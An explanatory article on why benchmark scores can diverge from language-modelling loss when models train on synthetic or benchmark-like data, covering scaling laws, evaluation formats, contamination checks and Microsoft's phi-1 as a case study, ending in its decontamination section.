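# How synthetic and benchmark-like training data separates benchmark scores from language-modelling loss

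## Loss, benchmark scores and what it means for them to come apart

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain it by feeding a neural network billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives more probability to whatever comes next. The loss measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data, and a benchmark score measures how many questions it gets right on a fixed test. Scores generally rise as loss falls, so developers can use loss as a convenient guide to ability. Loss can become a poor guide when the training data changes. Training on text that another language model wrote, or that somebody chose with a benchmark in mind, can give a model a much higher score than its loss on web text would suggest. The best-known case is Microsoft's Phi models, which are small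 models trained on generated textbooks.

### From next-token prediction to bits per byte

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a word or part of a word, which a separate component called the tokenizer produces. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it assigned probability p to the token that came next, its loss at that position is −ln p. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

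Cross-entropy loss is the average, over the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2.0 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%, on the correct token. Web-text loss is the loss on web pages that developers held out of training.

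Losses per token are hard to compare between models, because one tokenizer may cut a page into 1,000 tokens and another may cut it into 1,300. The usual remedy is to count per byte instead (in English, a byte is roughly one character). It relies on a simple observation from *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the total information in a text, as a given model measures it, is the same however one divides it up. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

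bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2).

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token. Dividing 2.0 by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.89 bits per token, and dividing that by 4.5 gives about 0.64 bits per byte.

Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes a widely used evaluation program, calls it tokenization-agnostic. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed bits per byte for models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. These models would all have tied if the tokenizer had no effect. But on English web text, the result was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two released tokenizers with equal vocabularies of 200,000 differed by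 0.88 bits per byte. The tokenizer gives common strings their own tokens, so even giving every token the same probability favours common text. Small gaps in bits per byte between different developers' models are therefore somewhat suspect. Experiments that keep the tokenizer fixed and change only the data avoid this problem.

### Compute, and why loss falls smoothly

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The standard estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. *Agentic Large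 Language Models* (2026) lists DeepMind's Chinchilla model as having 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its estimated compute is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The estimate leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, such as the part that grows with context length.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, on trends that span more than six orders of magnitude. The returns are steady and small. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and their exponent for compute (0.050) implies that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fits a formula with three parts:

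L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by having limited training text. Both terms shrink gradually as the model and dataset grow, and so does the total loss.

It is not known why the loss curve is so smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns many separate skills, each quite suddenly, starting with those needed most often to predict the training text. If the frequencies with which skills are needed follow a power law, the many small drops in loss add up to a power-law curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) complicates any explanation based on the statistics of language. In its experiments, small networks trained on random walks through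 a random graph still produced power-law loss curves, although the data contained no power law. But if Michaud and colleagues are even partly right, scores on a benchmark that depends on a few skills could jump while the average loss barely changes.

The curves also have limits as forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to runs with more compute. A more serious limit for comparing models is that researchers typically fit these laws while holding the architecture and training data constant, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. Kaplan and colleagues did find that loss on books or Wikipedia tracked loss on their own web test set, with a roughly constant offset, but all their models had trained on the same kind of web text. A model trained on different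 data may not follow the same curve.

### How a benchmark turns output into a score

Work on this subject often uses five benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions across 57 subjects and mainly tests knowledge. GSM8K consists of multi-step grade-school maths word problems, graded on the final number. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, and the evaluator runs each one against a set of tests. ARC contains grade-school science questions, split into Easy and Challenge sets. In HellaSwag, the model is given the start of an everyday description and chooses which of four continuations makes sense.

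There are two common ways to get an answer from a model to a question with fixed options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, illustrates both with a question from ARC-Easy: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

| | Multiple-choice evaluation | Cloze evaluation |
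|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, then the options with their letters: A for basalt, B for iron, C for magma, D for quartz | The question alone |
| What the evaluator compares | The model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D | The model's probabilities for the words "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| Correct if | B has the highest probability | "iron" has the highest probability, usually after a correction |

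The cloze form needs a correction because each extra token lowers a long answer's probability. Evaluators often divide the log-probability by the number of characters. Another method subtracts the log-probability of the same words without the question, so that an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" does not score below "bathtub" merely because it is rare.

A model's score can depend heavily on which of the two forms is used. Meta reported 78.6% for its Llama 3 8B model on ARC-Challenge with the options listed, while a public leaderboard gave the same model 60.2% in cloze form. The scores differ by 18 points even though the parameters, and therefore the web-text loss, are identical. Weak models, by contrast, do better in cloze form. Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance for about 400 billion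 tokens, while its cloze score was already well above chance. The model had therefore learned some of the tested knowledge before it could answer by choosing a letter.

There is also a mathematical reason why loss and accuracy can separate, even on the same text. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer as follows:

cost of the exact answer = cost of giving any of the listed options + cost of choosing the right one + cost of wording it in that particular way.

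Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model chooses. In one calculation for an untrained model on MMLU, the average correct answer took about 135 bits to encode, and 95.5 of those bits came from the low probability of the model giving any of the listed options. A model can therefore cut its loss on such text considerably without choosing better. The same researchers also examined 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers. Bits per byte on GSM8K's own text explained less than a tenth of the variance in GSM8K scores. Those networks were similar in size and training, so this is weak evidence about models whose compute differs a thousandfold.

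### Decoupling as a residual

"Above what the loss predicts" needs a definition. Take a set of reference models, plot each one's benchmark score against its web-text loss, and fit a curve f through the points. For any other model with loss L and score s, the residual is

r = s − f(L).

Decoupling means a residual clearly larger, in either direction, than the scatter of the reference models around their own curve.

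As an invented example, suppose a line fitted to the reference models pairs a loss of 0.80 bits per byte with a score of 35%, and a loss of 0.70 with 45%. Most of the models score within three percentage points of the line.

| Invented model | Web-text loss (bits per byte) | Predicted score | Observed score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 45% | 46% | +1 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 45% | 58% | +13 |
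| Model C | 0.80 | 35% | 45% | +10 |

Models A and B predict web text equally well, but A's benchmark score is ordinary for that loss and B's is 12 points higher, which makes B decoupled. Model C also has a large residual, but the cause is its high loss. Its score of 45% is unremarkable, and its developers trained it mostly on generated textbooks, so it is poor at predicting forum posts and product pages. A large residual can therefore come from a high score or a high loss, and finding out which takes further analysis.

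The size of the residual also depends on the reference set. If half the reference models had trained on the same textbooks as B, the curve would be higher and B's residual would be smaller. When developers do not publish a comparable loss, researchers may put compute on the horizontal axis instead, as *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) does. This slightly changes what the residual means, because a model that reaches a lower loss with the same compute will also tend to land above the curve.

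### What could produce the extra score

One possible explanation for higher benchmark scores without a noticeable drop in web-text loss is that the model has gained broader skill. Web-text loss is an average over every token, and few tokens on the web depend on multi-step arithmetic, for example. If one token in a thousand did, and a model cut its loss on those tokens by one nat, its average loss would fall by 0.001 nats. That drop would be too small to notice, but the model might solve many more word problems.

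Familiarity with the task format also affects benchmark scores. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to connect each letter with the option beside it and then produce a letter. Small models often do this badly and tend to answer "A" whatever the question. Training on multiple-choice questions can raise scores on every test that uses this format, including tests on subjects the training didn't cover.

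The third is narrow preparation for one benchmark. The training data covers the benchmark's kinds of question in similar phrasing, and the model improves on those questions but not much on related ones.

Test-set contamination is the extreme case. If the training data includes the benchmark's questions and answers, the model can score well by recalling the answers, without any gain in skill.

Other terms describe what developers put into training, rather than what the model gained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training. This includes adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text, and trying several data mixtures and keeping the one with the best benchmark results. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it sharply from contamination. In *Synthetic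 Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues study benchmark-adjacent data, meaning synthetic text that closely resembles the benchmark but does not contain the test set. Generating thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K produces benchmark-adjacent data, while adding general exam practice is a looser form of training on the test task.

Semantic duplicates, which are training examples with the same content as a test question in different words, are a borderline case of contamination. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) counts paraphrases and near-duplicates as contamination. It is more useful to keep the word for the benchmark's own questions, because a text search finds copies easily but can miss rewordings.

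Knowing what data a model was trained on is not enough to tell what it learned. Training on thousands of GSM8K-style problems might teach a model arithmetic, or only how to answer GSM8K-style problems.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern when someone changes the test.

| Change to the test | Broader skill | Format familiarity | Narrow preparation | Test-set contamination |
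|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from multiple choice to cloze | Gain stays | Gain largely disappears | Some gain stays | Some gain stays |
| Use other benchmarks of the same skill | Gain appears there too | Gain appears only where the format matches | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Use fresh questions in the same format | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain shrinks as the questions move away from the original style | Gain disappears |
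| Give every model the same practice first | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain shrinks if the practice resembles the benchmark | Gain on memorised questions can survive |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues both switch the format and give every model equal practice. The practice is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the same task data. Fine-tuning on enough maths problems teaches maths as well as format. So when a gap closes after fine-tuning, the leading model's advantage may still have been partly real skill that the others have now learned.

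Fresh questions have a different weakness, since they may be harder than the originals. A drop in score is hard to interpret until other models, without special preparation, have been tested on both versions. Thankaraj and colleagues address this with a held-out set that requires the same capability as the benchmark. They also rewrite GSM8K problems to change the story but keep the solution steps the same. A model that has learned the reasoning should still be able to solve the rewritten problems.

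A contaminated model should also do better on test questions that occur in its training data than on equally hard ones that do not. Checking this requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. Those with access can search the data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Finding no matches in such a search rules out copies and many paraphrases. It is much weaker evidence that benchmark-adjacent data is absent, because such data contains no copied questions.

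More than one explanation can also contribute to the same gain. Suppose the hypothetical model B, which has a residual of 13 points, is tested on the same benchmark in cloze form, and its residual against the reference models' cloze scores is only 4 points. Familiarity with the original format is then the most likely source of most of the gain. If those 4 points also remain on new questions and on other tests of the same subject, broader skill is the best explanation for the rest.

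## How the choice of pretraining data changes what loss predicts

Loss predicts benchmark scores well across many models, often to within a few points. The broadest evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared 31 public base models from different developers. The title mentions compression because text to which a model assigns probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower loss on some text could compress it into a smaller file.

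### A straight line through 31 models

Huang and colleagues collected separate text for each of three abilities. They used web pages from Common Crawl (a public web archive) for knowledge and common sense, code from GitHub (mostly Python) for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They chose the newest text they could get, from June to October 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured each model's loss in bits per character, using the same context length for every model, and compared the losses with average scores on 12 benchmarks.

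| Area | Text used to measure loss | Benchmarks | Correlation of loss with average score | Typical error of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Common Crawl | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | GitHub | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as loss falls. These correlations are strong considering that rewording a prompt can move a benchmark score by a couple of points.

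The relationship between loss and benchmark score may not be linear everywhere. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), Luo, Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison for code and found a logarithmic curve. They suggest that the earlier straight line was the tail of that curve. This changes the function f in the residual r = s − f(L), but a model's score can still be above or below the curve.

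### The models above the line

Three of Alibaba's Qwen models departed from the line, scoring higher on mathematics than their loss predicted. The table compares one of them with two models that had nearly the same loss on the mathematics papers. MATH is a set of competition problems, SAT-Math comes from the American college entrance exam, and MMLU-Math is the mathematical part of MMLU.

| Model | Bits per character | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-Math | MMLU-Math |
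|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0.450 | 55.7% | 26.1% | 57.3% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.443 | 33.4% | 11.8% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama 1 30B | 0.456 | 32.1% | 6.6% | 36.4% | 44.9% |

Huang and colleagues looked for signs that the models had been trained on the benchmark questions. Their method takes the 20% of tokens in a question to which the model assigns the lowest probability. If even those tokens have a high probability, the model was probably trained on the question. The Qwen models stood out on GSM8K and MATH, and their results suggested that their training data included the training questions from both benchmarks and the test questions from MATH.

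But leaked questions may not explain the whole lead. Qwen 14B was also ahead on SAT-Math, where the researchers reported no sign of leakage, so it may have had some broader skill. Its lead almost disappeared on MMLU-Math, although all the models' scores there fell within about 20 points, which makes differences harder to detect. Huang and colleagues excluded the Qwen models when they fitted the mathematics line, so the correlation of −0.953 describes only the remaining models.

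DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, was also consistently above the line. Its 6.7-billion-parameter version had almost the same loss on GitHub code as StarCoder2 7B (0.262 and 0.266 bits per character), but it scored 12 points higher on both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. On DS-1000, which tests data-science code, the two models tied at about 31%. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had trained on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but they had no reliable way to check. The scores are consistent with that suspicion, because such data would help more on those two tests than on DS-1000.

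The researchers also made a straight line more likely by scoring MMLU in cloze form, which they chose to reduce the effect of practice with multiple-choice questions. They cite a DeepSeek experiment in which adding such questions to the training data raised multiple-choice scores by more than 10 points but did not change scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without answer options.

They also matched the text used to measure loss to the ability being tested. The correlation became much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with loss on Common Crawl, or knowledge scores with loss on GitHub code. The effect was smaller for MMLU, where the correlation strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930 when they replaced web pages with textbooks. These results support using loss on relevant text to predict scores, and give less support to the idea that loss on general web text predicts every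 ability.

### A formula linking two losses

Public models differ in size, tokenizer, architecture and data all at once. Isolating the effect of data requires training models from scratch. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 of them, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from general web pages to pure source code. They looked for a rule that converts a model's loss on one kind of text into its loss on another, and found that this formula, a shifted power law, fits well:

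L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x is the model's loss on the first text, such as held-out web pages, and L_y is its loss on the second. When the second text is a benchmark, L_y is the loss on the correct answer in cloze form.

E_x is the floor for the first text, like E in the Chinchilla formula, so L_x − E_x is the part of the loss that more parameters and data could still remove. E_y is the corresponding floor for the benchmark, and it depends on the training data too. A model trained only on source code will have a high floor on questions about everyday life, however large it gets.

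K sets the scale of the relationship, and the exponent κ (kappa) sets its curvature. If κ is 1, the relationship between the two losses is linear. If κ is below 1, each further cut in web-text loss brings a larger improvement on the benchmark than the one before. If κ is above 1, each further cut brings a smaller improvement.

Take models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. For HellaSwag, the fitted values are K = 0.93, κ = 1.08, E_x = 1.97 and E_y = 2.12. A model with a loss of 2.50 on FineWeb-Edu should then have a HellaSwag loss of

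0.93 × (2.50 − 1.97)^1.08 + 2.12 ≈ 2.59.

ARC-Easy has a very different curve, with K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and E_y = 0.07. Calculating both at three levels of web-text loss gives:

| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Predicted HellaSwag loss | Predicted ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.79 |
| 2.20 | 2.31 | 2.83 |

HellaSwag loss falls almost in step with web-text loss. ARC-Easy improves nearly as much over the last 0.3 drop in web-text loss as over the 0.5 drop before it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that science questions resemble a rare part of the web, which models learn only when they are larger or later in training.

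Changing the training data changes the constants. The estimated floor for HellaSwag was 2.12 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 after training on StarCoder, a dataset of source code. If the fit is right, no amount of extra code would close that gap. The floors are extrapolations, though, and the researchers regard them as the most fragile part of the method. The method's predictions still held for models trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest ones used in the fit.

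Accuracy was harder to predict than loss. Weak models guess at random, so accuracy can stay flat while the loss on the correct answer steadily falls (Du and colleagues describe a loss threshold that a model must pass before it beats chance). Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relationship between web-text loss and benchmark error differed across the six training datasets, but the relationship between loss on the correct answer and benchmark error was roughly the same for all of them. This suggests that the training data affected accuracy mainly by changing how well the model predicted correct answers. The same may not be true of a model whose extra score comes from familiarity with the multiple-choice format.

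### Changing one thing at a time

In *LLMs on the Line* (ICML 2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues investigated which decisions in building a model move it to a different curve. They studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different points in training.

The researchers plotted checkpoints from one training recipe by validation loss and benchmark loss, and the points formed a curve. They then changed one part of the recipe and plotted the new checkpoints. If these fell on the old curve, the change had affected only how far along it a model got for a given amount of training. If they formed a new curve, the same validation loss corresponded to a different benchmark loss.

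They trained their own models, most with about 420 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), or The Pile (a mixture of sources) with copyrighted material removed. They also used published models to fill in some combinations. The benchmarks included HellaSwag, MMLU and both ARC sets.

| What they changed | Alternatives | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | Large shift |
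| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT (transformers), Mamba (a state-space model) | Slight |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

Mamba and transformer models had similar benchmark losses when they had trained on the same data and reached the same validation loss. This is surprising because the two architectures process text very differently. A transformer attends directly to earlier tokens, while Mamba, a state-space model, carries forward a running summary of them.

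The individual models show how much more the data mattered. Each of these had trained on about 8 billion tokens, and lower numbers are better throughout:

| Training data | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Average loss on five validation sets | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
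| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and The Pile predicted FineWeb-Edu almost equally well, with losses of 3.29 and 3.32. But the C4 model did better on HellaSwag and the Pile model did better on MMLU, so neither dataset was better overall at a similar loss.

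Averaging the loss over several kinds of text did not remove the problem. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average validation loss, 3.58, but their MMLU losses were 2.24 and 5.33. The size of that gap calls for some caution because MMLU loss was evidently sensitive at this scale. A slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu, with 365 million parameters, had an MMLU loss of 3.52, although its loss on FineWeb-Edu was only 0.08 higher. The HellaSwag differences are smaller but steadier.

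The one exception was that some published models did not follow the curves of the researchers' own models, even with the same data and architecture. Those published models used weight tying, which means they used the same parameters to read input tokens and predict output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it. Their results also come mainly from small models, and they used intermediate checkpoints in place of complete shorter runs.

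The study has two limits that matter more for models like Phi. The researchers measured loss on the correct answer in cloze form, which can fall without any change in accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly along the curve. The three datasets were also collections of existing text, not textbooks generated by a language model. The study therefore shows that ordinary differences in data are enough to move the curve, but not how far generated textbooks would move it or whether accuracy would change by a similar amount.

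Later work mostly agrees on the role of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss had similar abilities across sizes, amounts of training and even randomised architectures, as long as the composition of the training data stayed fixed. For some tasks, the curve of ability against loss was irregular, and ability sometimes got worse as loss improved.

The proportions of a mixture matter as well as its sources. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same web, code, mathematics and other sources, but in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

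However, a change in the data does not always produce a new curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that repeated the same documents with runs that added paraphrases of them. Both kinds of run fell on a single curve from validation loss to benchmark performance, probably because paraphrases keep the subject matter of the originals, so the mix of topics stays roughly the same. Generated exercises on selected school subjects would change that mix much more.

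### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

Changing the text used to measure loss, which the comparisons so far kept fixed while varying the training data, can also change the conclusion. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a mixture of web pages, code, books and other sources. They measured loss separately on C4 and on code in 100 programming languages.

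| Benchmark | With loss measured on C4 | With loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training datasets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models and benchmark scores, and only the horizontal axis differs. The reversal probably happens because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on RedPajama reaches a low loss on code fairly early, before its English is very good. A C4 model with the same loss on code has usually had far more training and is better at English. Its benchmark scores look high for its loss because it is bad at code, much as the invented Model C's did because it was bad at web text.

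Lourie and colleagues also examined 46 tasks from the same earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped.

This result seems to contradict the nearly linear relationship Huang and colleagues found because the two studies tested very different situations. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models and matched the validation text to the task. In the other study, many of the 46 tasks were too hard for the smaller models, and a model that is guessing shows no trend. The 39% figure is therefore a good reason to be cautious when forecasting individual benchmarks from small models, but it doesn't measure the share of benchmarks on which loss is uninformative for large models.

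The same task could give different results in different laboratories' experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects, using C4 to measure loss in both. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one project and improved smoothly in the other. The projects differed in the number of answer options, among other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

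Developers meet the same problem when they use loss to choose between training recipes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters whose developers used loss on held-out training documents to predict the best batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. They tested the prediction in a training run of 2 trillion tokens. Halving the batch size should not have helped, according to the prediction, but it significantly improved scores on ten benchmarks and worsened them on one, with no significant change on the other 48.

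The developers then checked how well loss on different validation texts ranked models. Agreement with the ranking by average benchmark score was only 42% for held-out training documents, compared with 87% for selected web documents, 93% for benchmark data and 94% for selected code. The code figure is partly circular, because the developers had chosen the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. The web figure suggests that loss on ordinary text can still be a good guide if the text is relevant.

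Comparisons of model designs also depend on the choice of validation set. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compared models that read text as tokens with models that read individual bytes. At one compute budget, all five alternatives beat the baseline on one validation set, but only one did on the other. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, warns that a narrow or biased validation set can lead developers to choose the wrong training mixture. The risk is particularly high with automated methods, which adjust the mixture to minimise whatever loss they are given.

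### What "loss predicts capability" can mean

When the training mixture is fixed, the claim that loss predicts benchmark scores has a fairly clear meaning. A model with lower loss on a relevant validation set will usually do better on benchmarks, whether the lower loss came from more parameters, more text or a better architecture. The claim is about averages, so it can fail for particular models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every modified training method beat the unmodified one in mean accuracy, but the method with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy. The differences on individual benchmarks were too noisy to rank similar methods.

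When models are trained on different data mixtures, their average loss on web text doesn't show which kinds of text each model predicts well. Two models can have the same average loss because one is better at predicting encyclopaedia articles and the other at predicting shopping pages, but only the first is likely to have an advantage on MMLU. Loss can still predict benchmark scores across a large collection of models, as it did for Huang and colleagues, if size and amount of training make much more difference than the choice of data. It is much less reliable for comparing two models of similar size, which is the comparison a developer would make to find out whether generated textbooks have helped.

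One remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that are most informative about a given ability. Ge and colleagues learned a weight for each token, and their predictions of benchmark scores typically missed by about three percentage points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also rejects the assumption that average loss is enough, and trains a small network to predict future scores from individual token losses and the model's earlier scores.

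Another remedy is to measure loss on the benchmarks themselves, and *InfoLaw* (2026) finds a nearly linear relationship between that loss and performance. This loss is useful for forecasting scores but less useful for detecting decoupling, because training on text that resembles a benchmark can both lower the loss on its questions and raise the score. A model trained narrowly for the benchmark would then still fit the curve. Even the weighted method of Ge and colleagues relied on 550 examples drawn largely from the benchmarks it was meant to predict.

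A residual, the gap between a model's benchmark score and the score predicted from its loss on general web text, can reveal that the model's training data was unusual. But ordinary filtering for educational pages also produces a residual, even without any test preparation. The residual may also shrink or change sign when loss is measured on different text. Before treating it as evidence about a model, one would want to measure it on several validation sets and include reference models whose training mixtures are known.

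## Phi-1 and phi-1.5: small models trained on generated textbooks

In 2023, Microsoft Research released two small language models, each with 1.3 billion parameters. Phi-1, released in June, writes Python code. Phi-1.5, released in September, also handles everyday English. Both matched much larger models of the time on popular benchmarks. Another language model had written much of their training text, so they became the standard example in arguments about whether generated textbooks teach a model or only prepare it for tests.

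### How Microsoft built phi-1

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, argued that most public code is poor teaching material. Many files depend on other files, or only set constants and configure buttons, and the interesting algorithms often appear in long functions with little explanation. The researchers wanted training text that was "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced", like a good textbook, so they put together three datasets.

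Phi-1's largest training dataset was filtered code. The researchers began with about 35 billion tokens of Python from The Stack, a public code collection, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for how much they would teach a beginner. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, ran it over the rest, and kept about 6 billion tokens.

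The second dataset contains just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks generated by GPT-3.5. Language models tend to produce similar text when given the same prompt repeatedly, so the researchers varied the topic and the intended audience. One sample passage defines a singular matrix, gives a short function that checks for one, and applies the function to an example.

GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises, totalling about 180 million tokens. Each gives the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do, followed by a solution. HumanEval problems have the same layout.

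The researchers pretrained phi-1-base on the filtered code and the textbooks, making about eight passes for a total of slightly over 50 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on the exercises to produce phi-1. The batch size and number of steps imply up to about 3.1 billion tokens of fine-tuning, or 17 passes through the exercises. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps and kept the best one, but they don't explain how they chose it.

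They also trained models with 350 million parameters, which help to show what each dataset contributed. The scores are for one attempt per problem.

| Parameters | Training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| 350 million | Filtered code | 17.7% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises (phi-1-small) | 45% |
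| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks (phi-1-base) | 29% |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises (phi-1) | 50.6% |

Filtering clearly helped, even though the model with unfiltered code had trained for more than twice as long. Adding the textbooks raised the small model's score by 2.4 points, or only four of HumanEval's 164 problems. Despite the paper's title, the practice exercises raised it by about 25 points, roughly ten times as much as the textbooks did. They also added about 22 points to the large model's score, though they made up less than 3% of the data.

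### The claim to break scaling laws

Gunasekar and colleagues say their work shows the power of high-quality data in "breaking existing scaling laws". For comparison, StarCoder, an open code model from May 2023, has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of 6ND, its training took about 9.3 × 10²² operations, around 230 times as many as phi-1's pretraining. StarCoder scored 33.6% on HumanEval, or 40.8% with a more helpful prompt. Phi-1 scored higher than that, and slightly above the 47% of GPT-3.5, the model that had written its exercises.

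The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues describe loss and assume that the kind of training data stays the same. Gunasekar and colleagues changed the data and reported benchmark scores, so their result is compatible with those laws. It does contradict the looser belief that a high score on a coding benchmark requires a large model and a huge dataset.

The estimate also leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and the compute Microsoft used to generate more than a million pages' worth of text with it. Phi-1 therefore shows how little compute it takes to build a small specialist model once a large general model exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how much compute the same ability would take from scratch.

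### Removing the exercises that resembled HumanEval

The gain from the exercises was so large that Gunasekar and colleagues checked whether the exercises overlapped with HumanEval. They first searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a HumanEval description and an exercise. Four HumanEval problems had such a match, and all four were false alarms. In one pair, both texts define the frequency of an integer in a list but then ask for different calculations.

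A word search misses rewordings, so the researchers also compared the code itself. They used a small code model to turn each program into a list of numbers, so that programs with a similar purpose got similar lists. They also compared the programs' grammatical structure, ignoring names and comments. They then removed every exercise that was too similar to a HumanEval problem and fine-tuned the model again on the rest.

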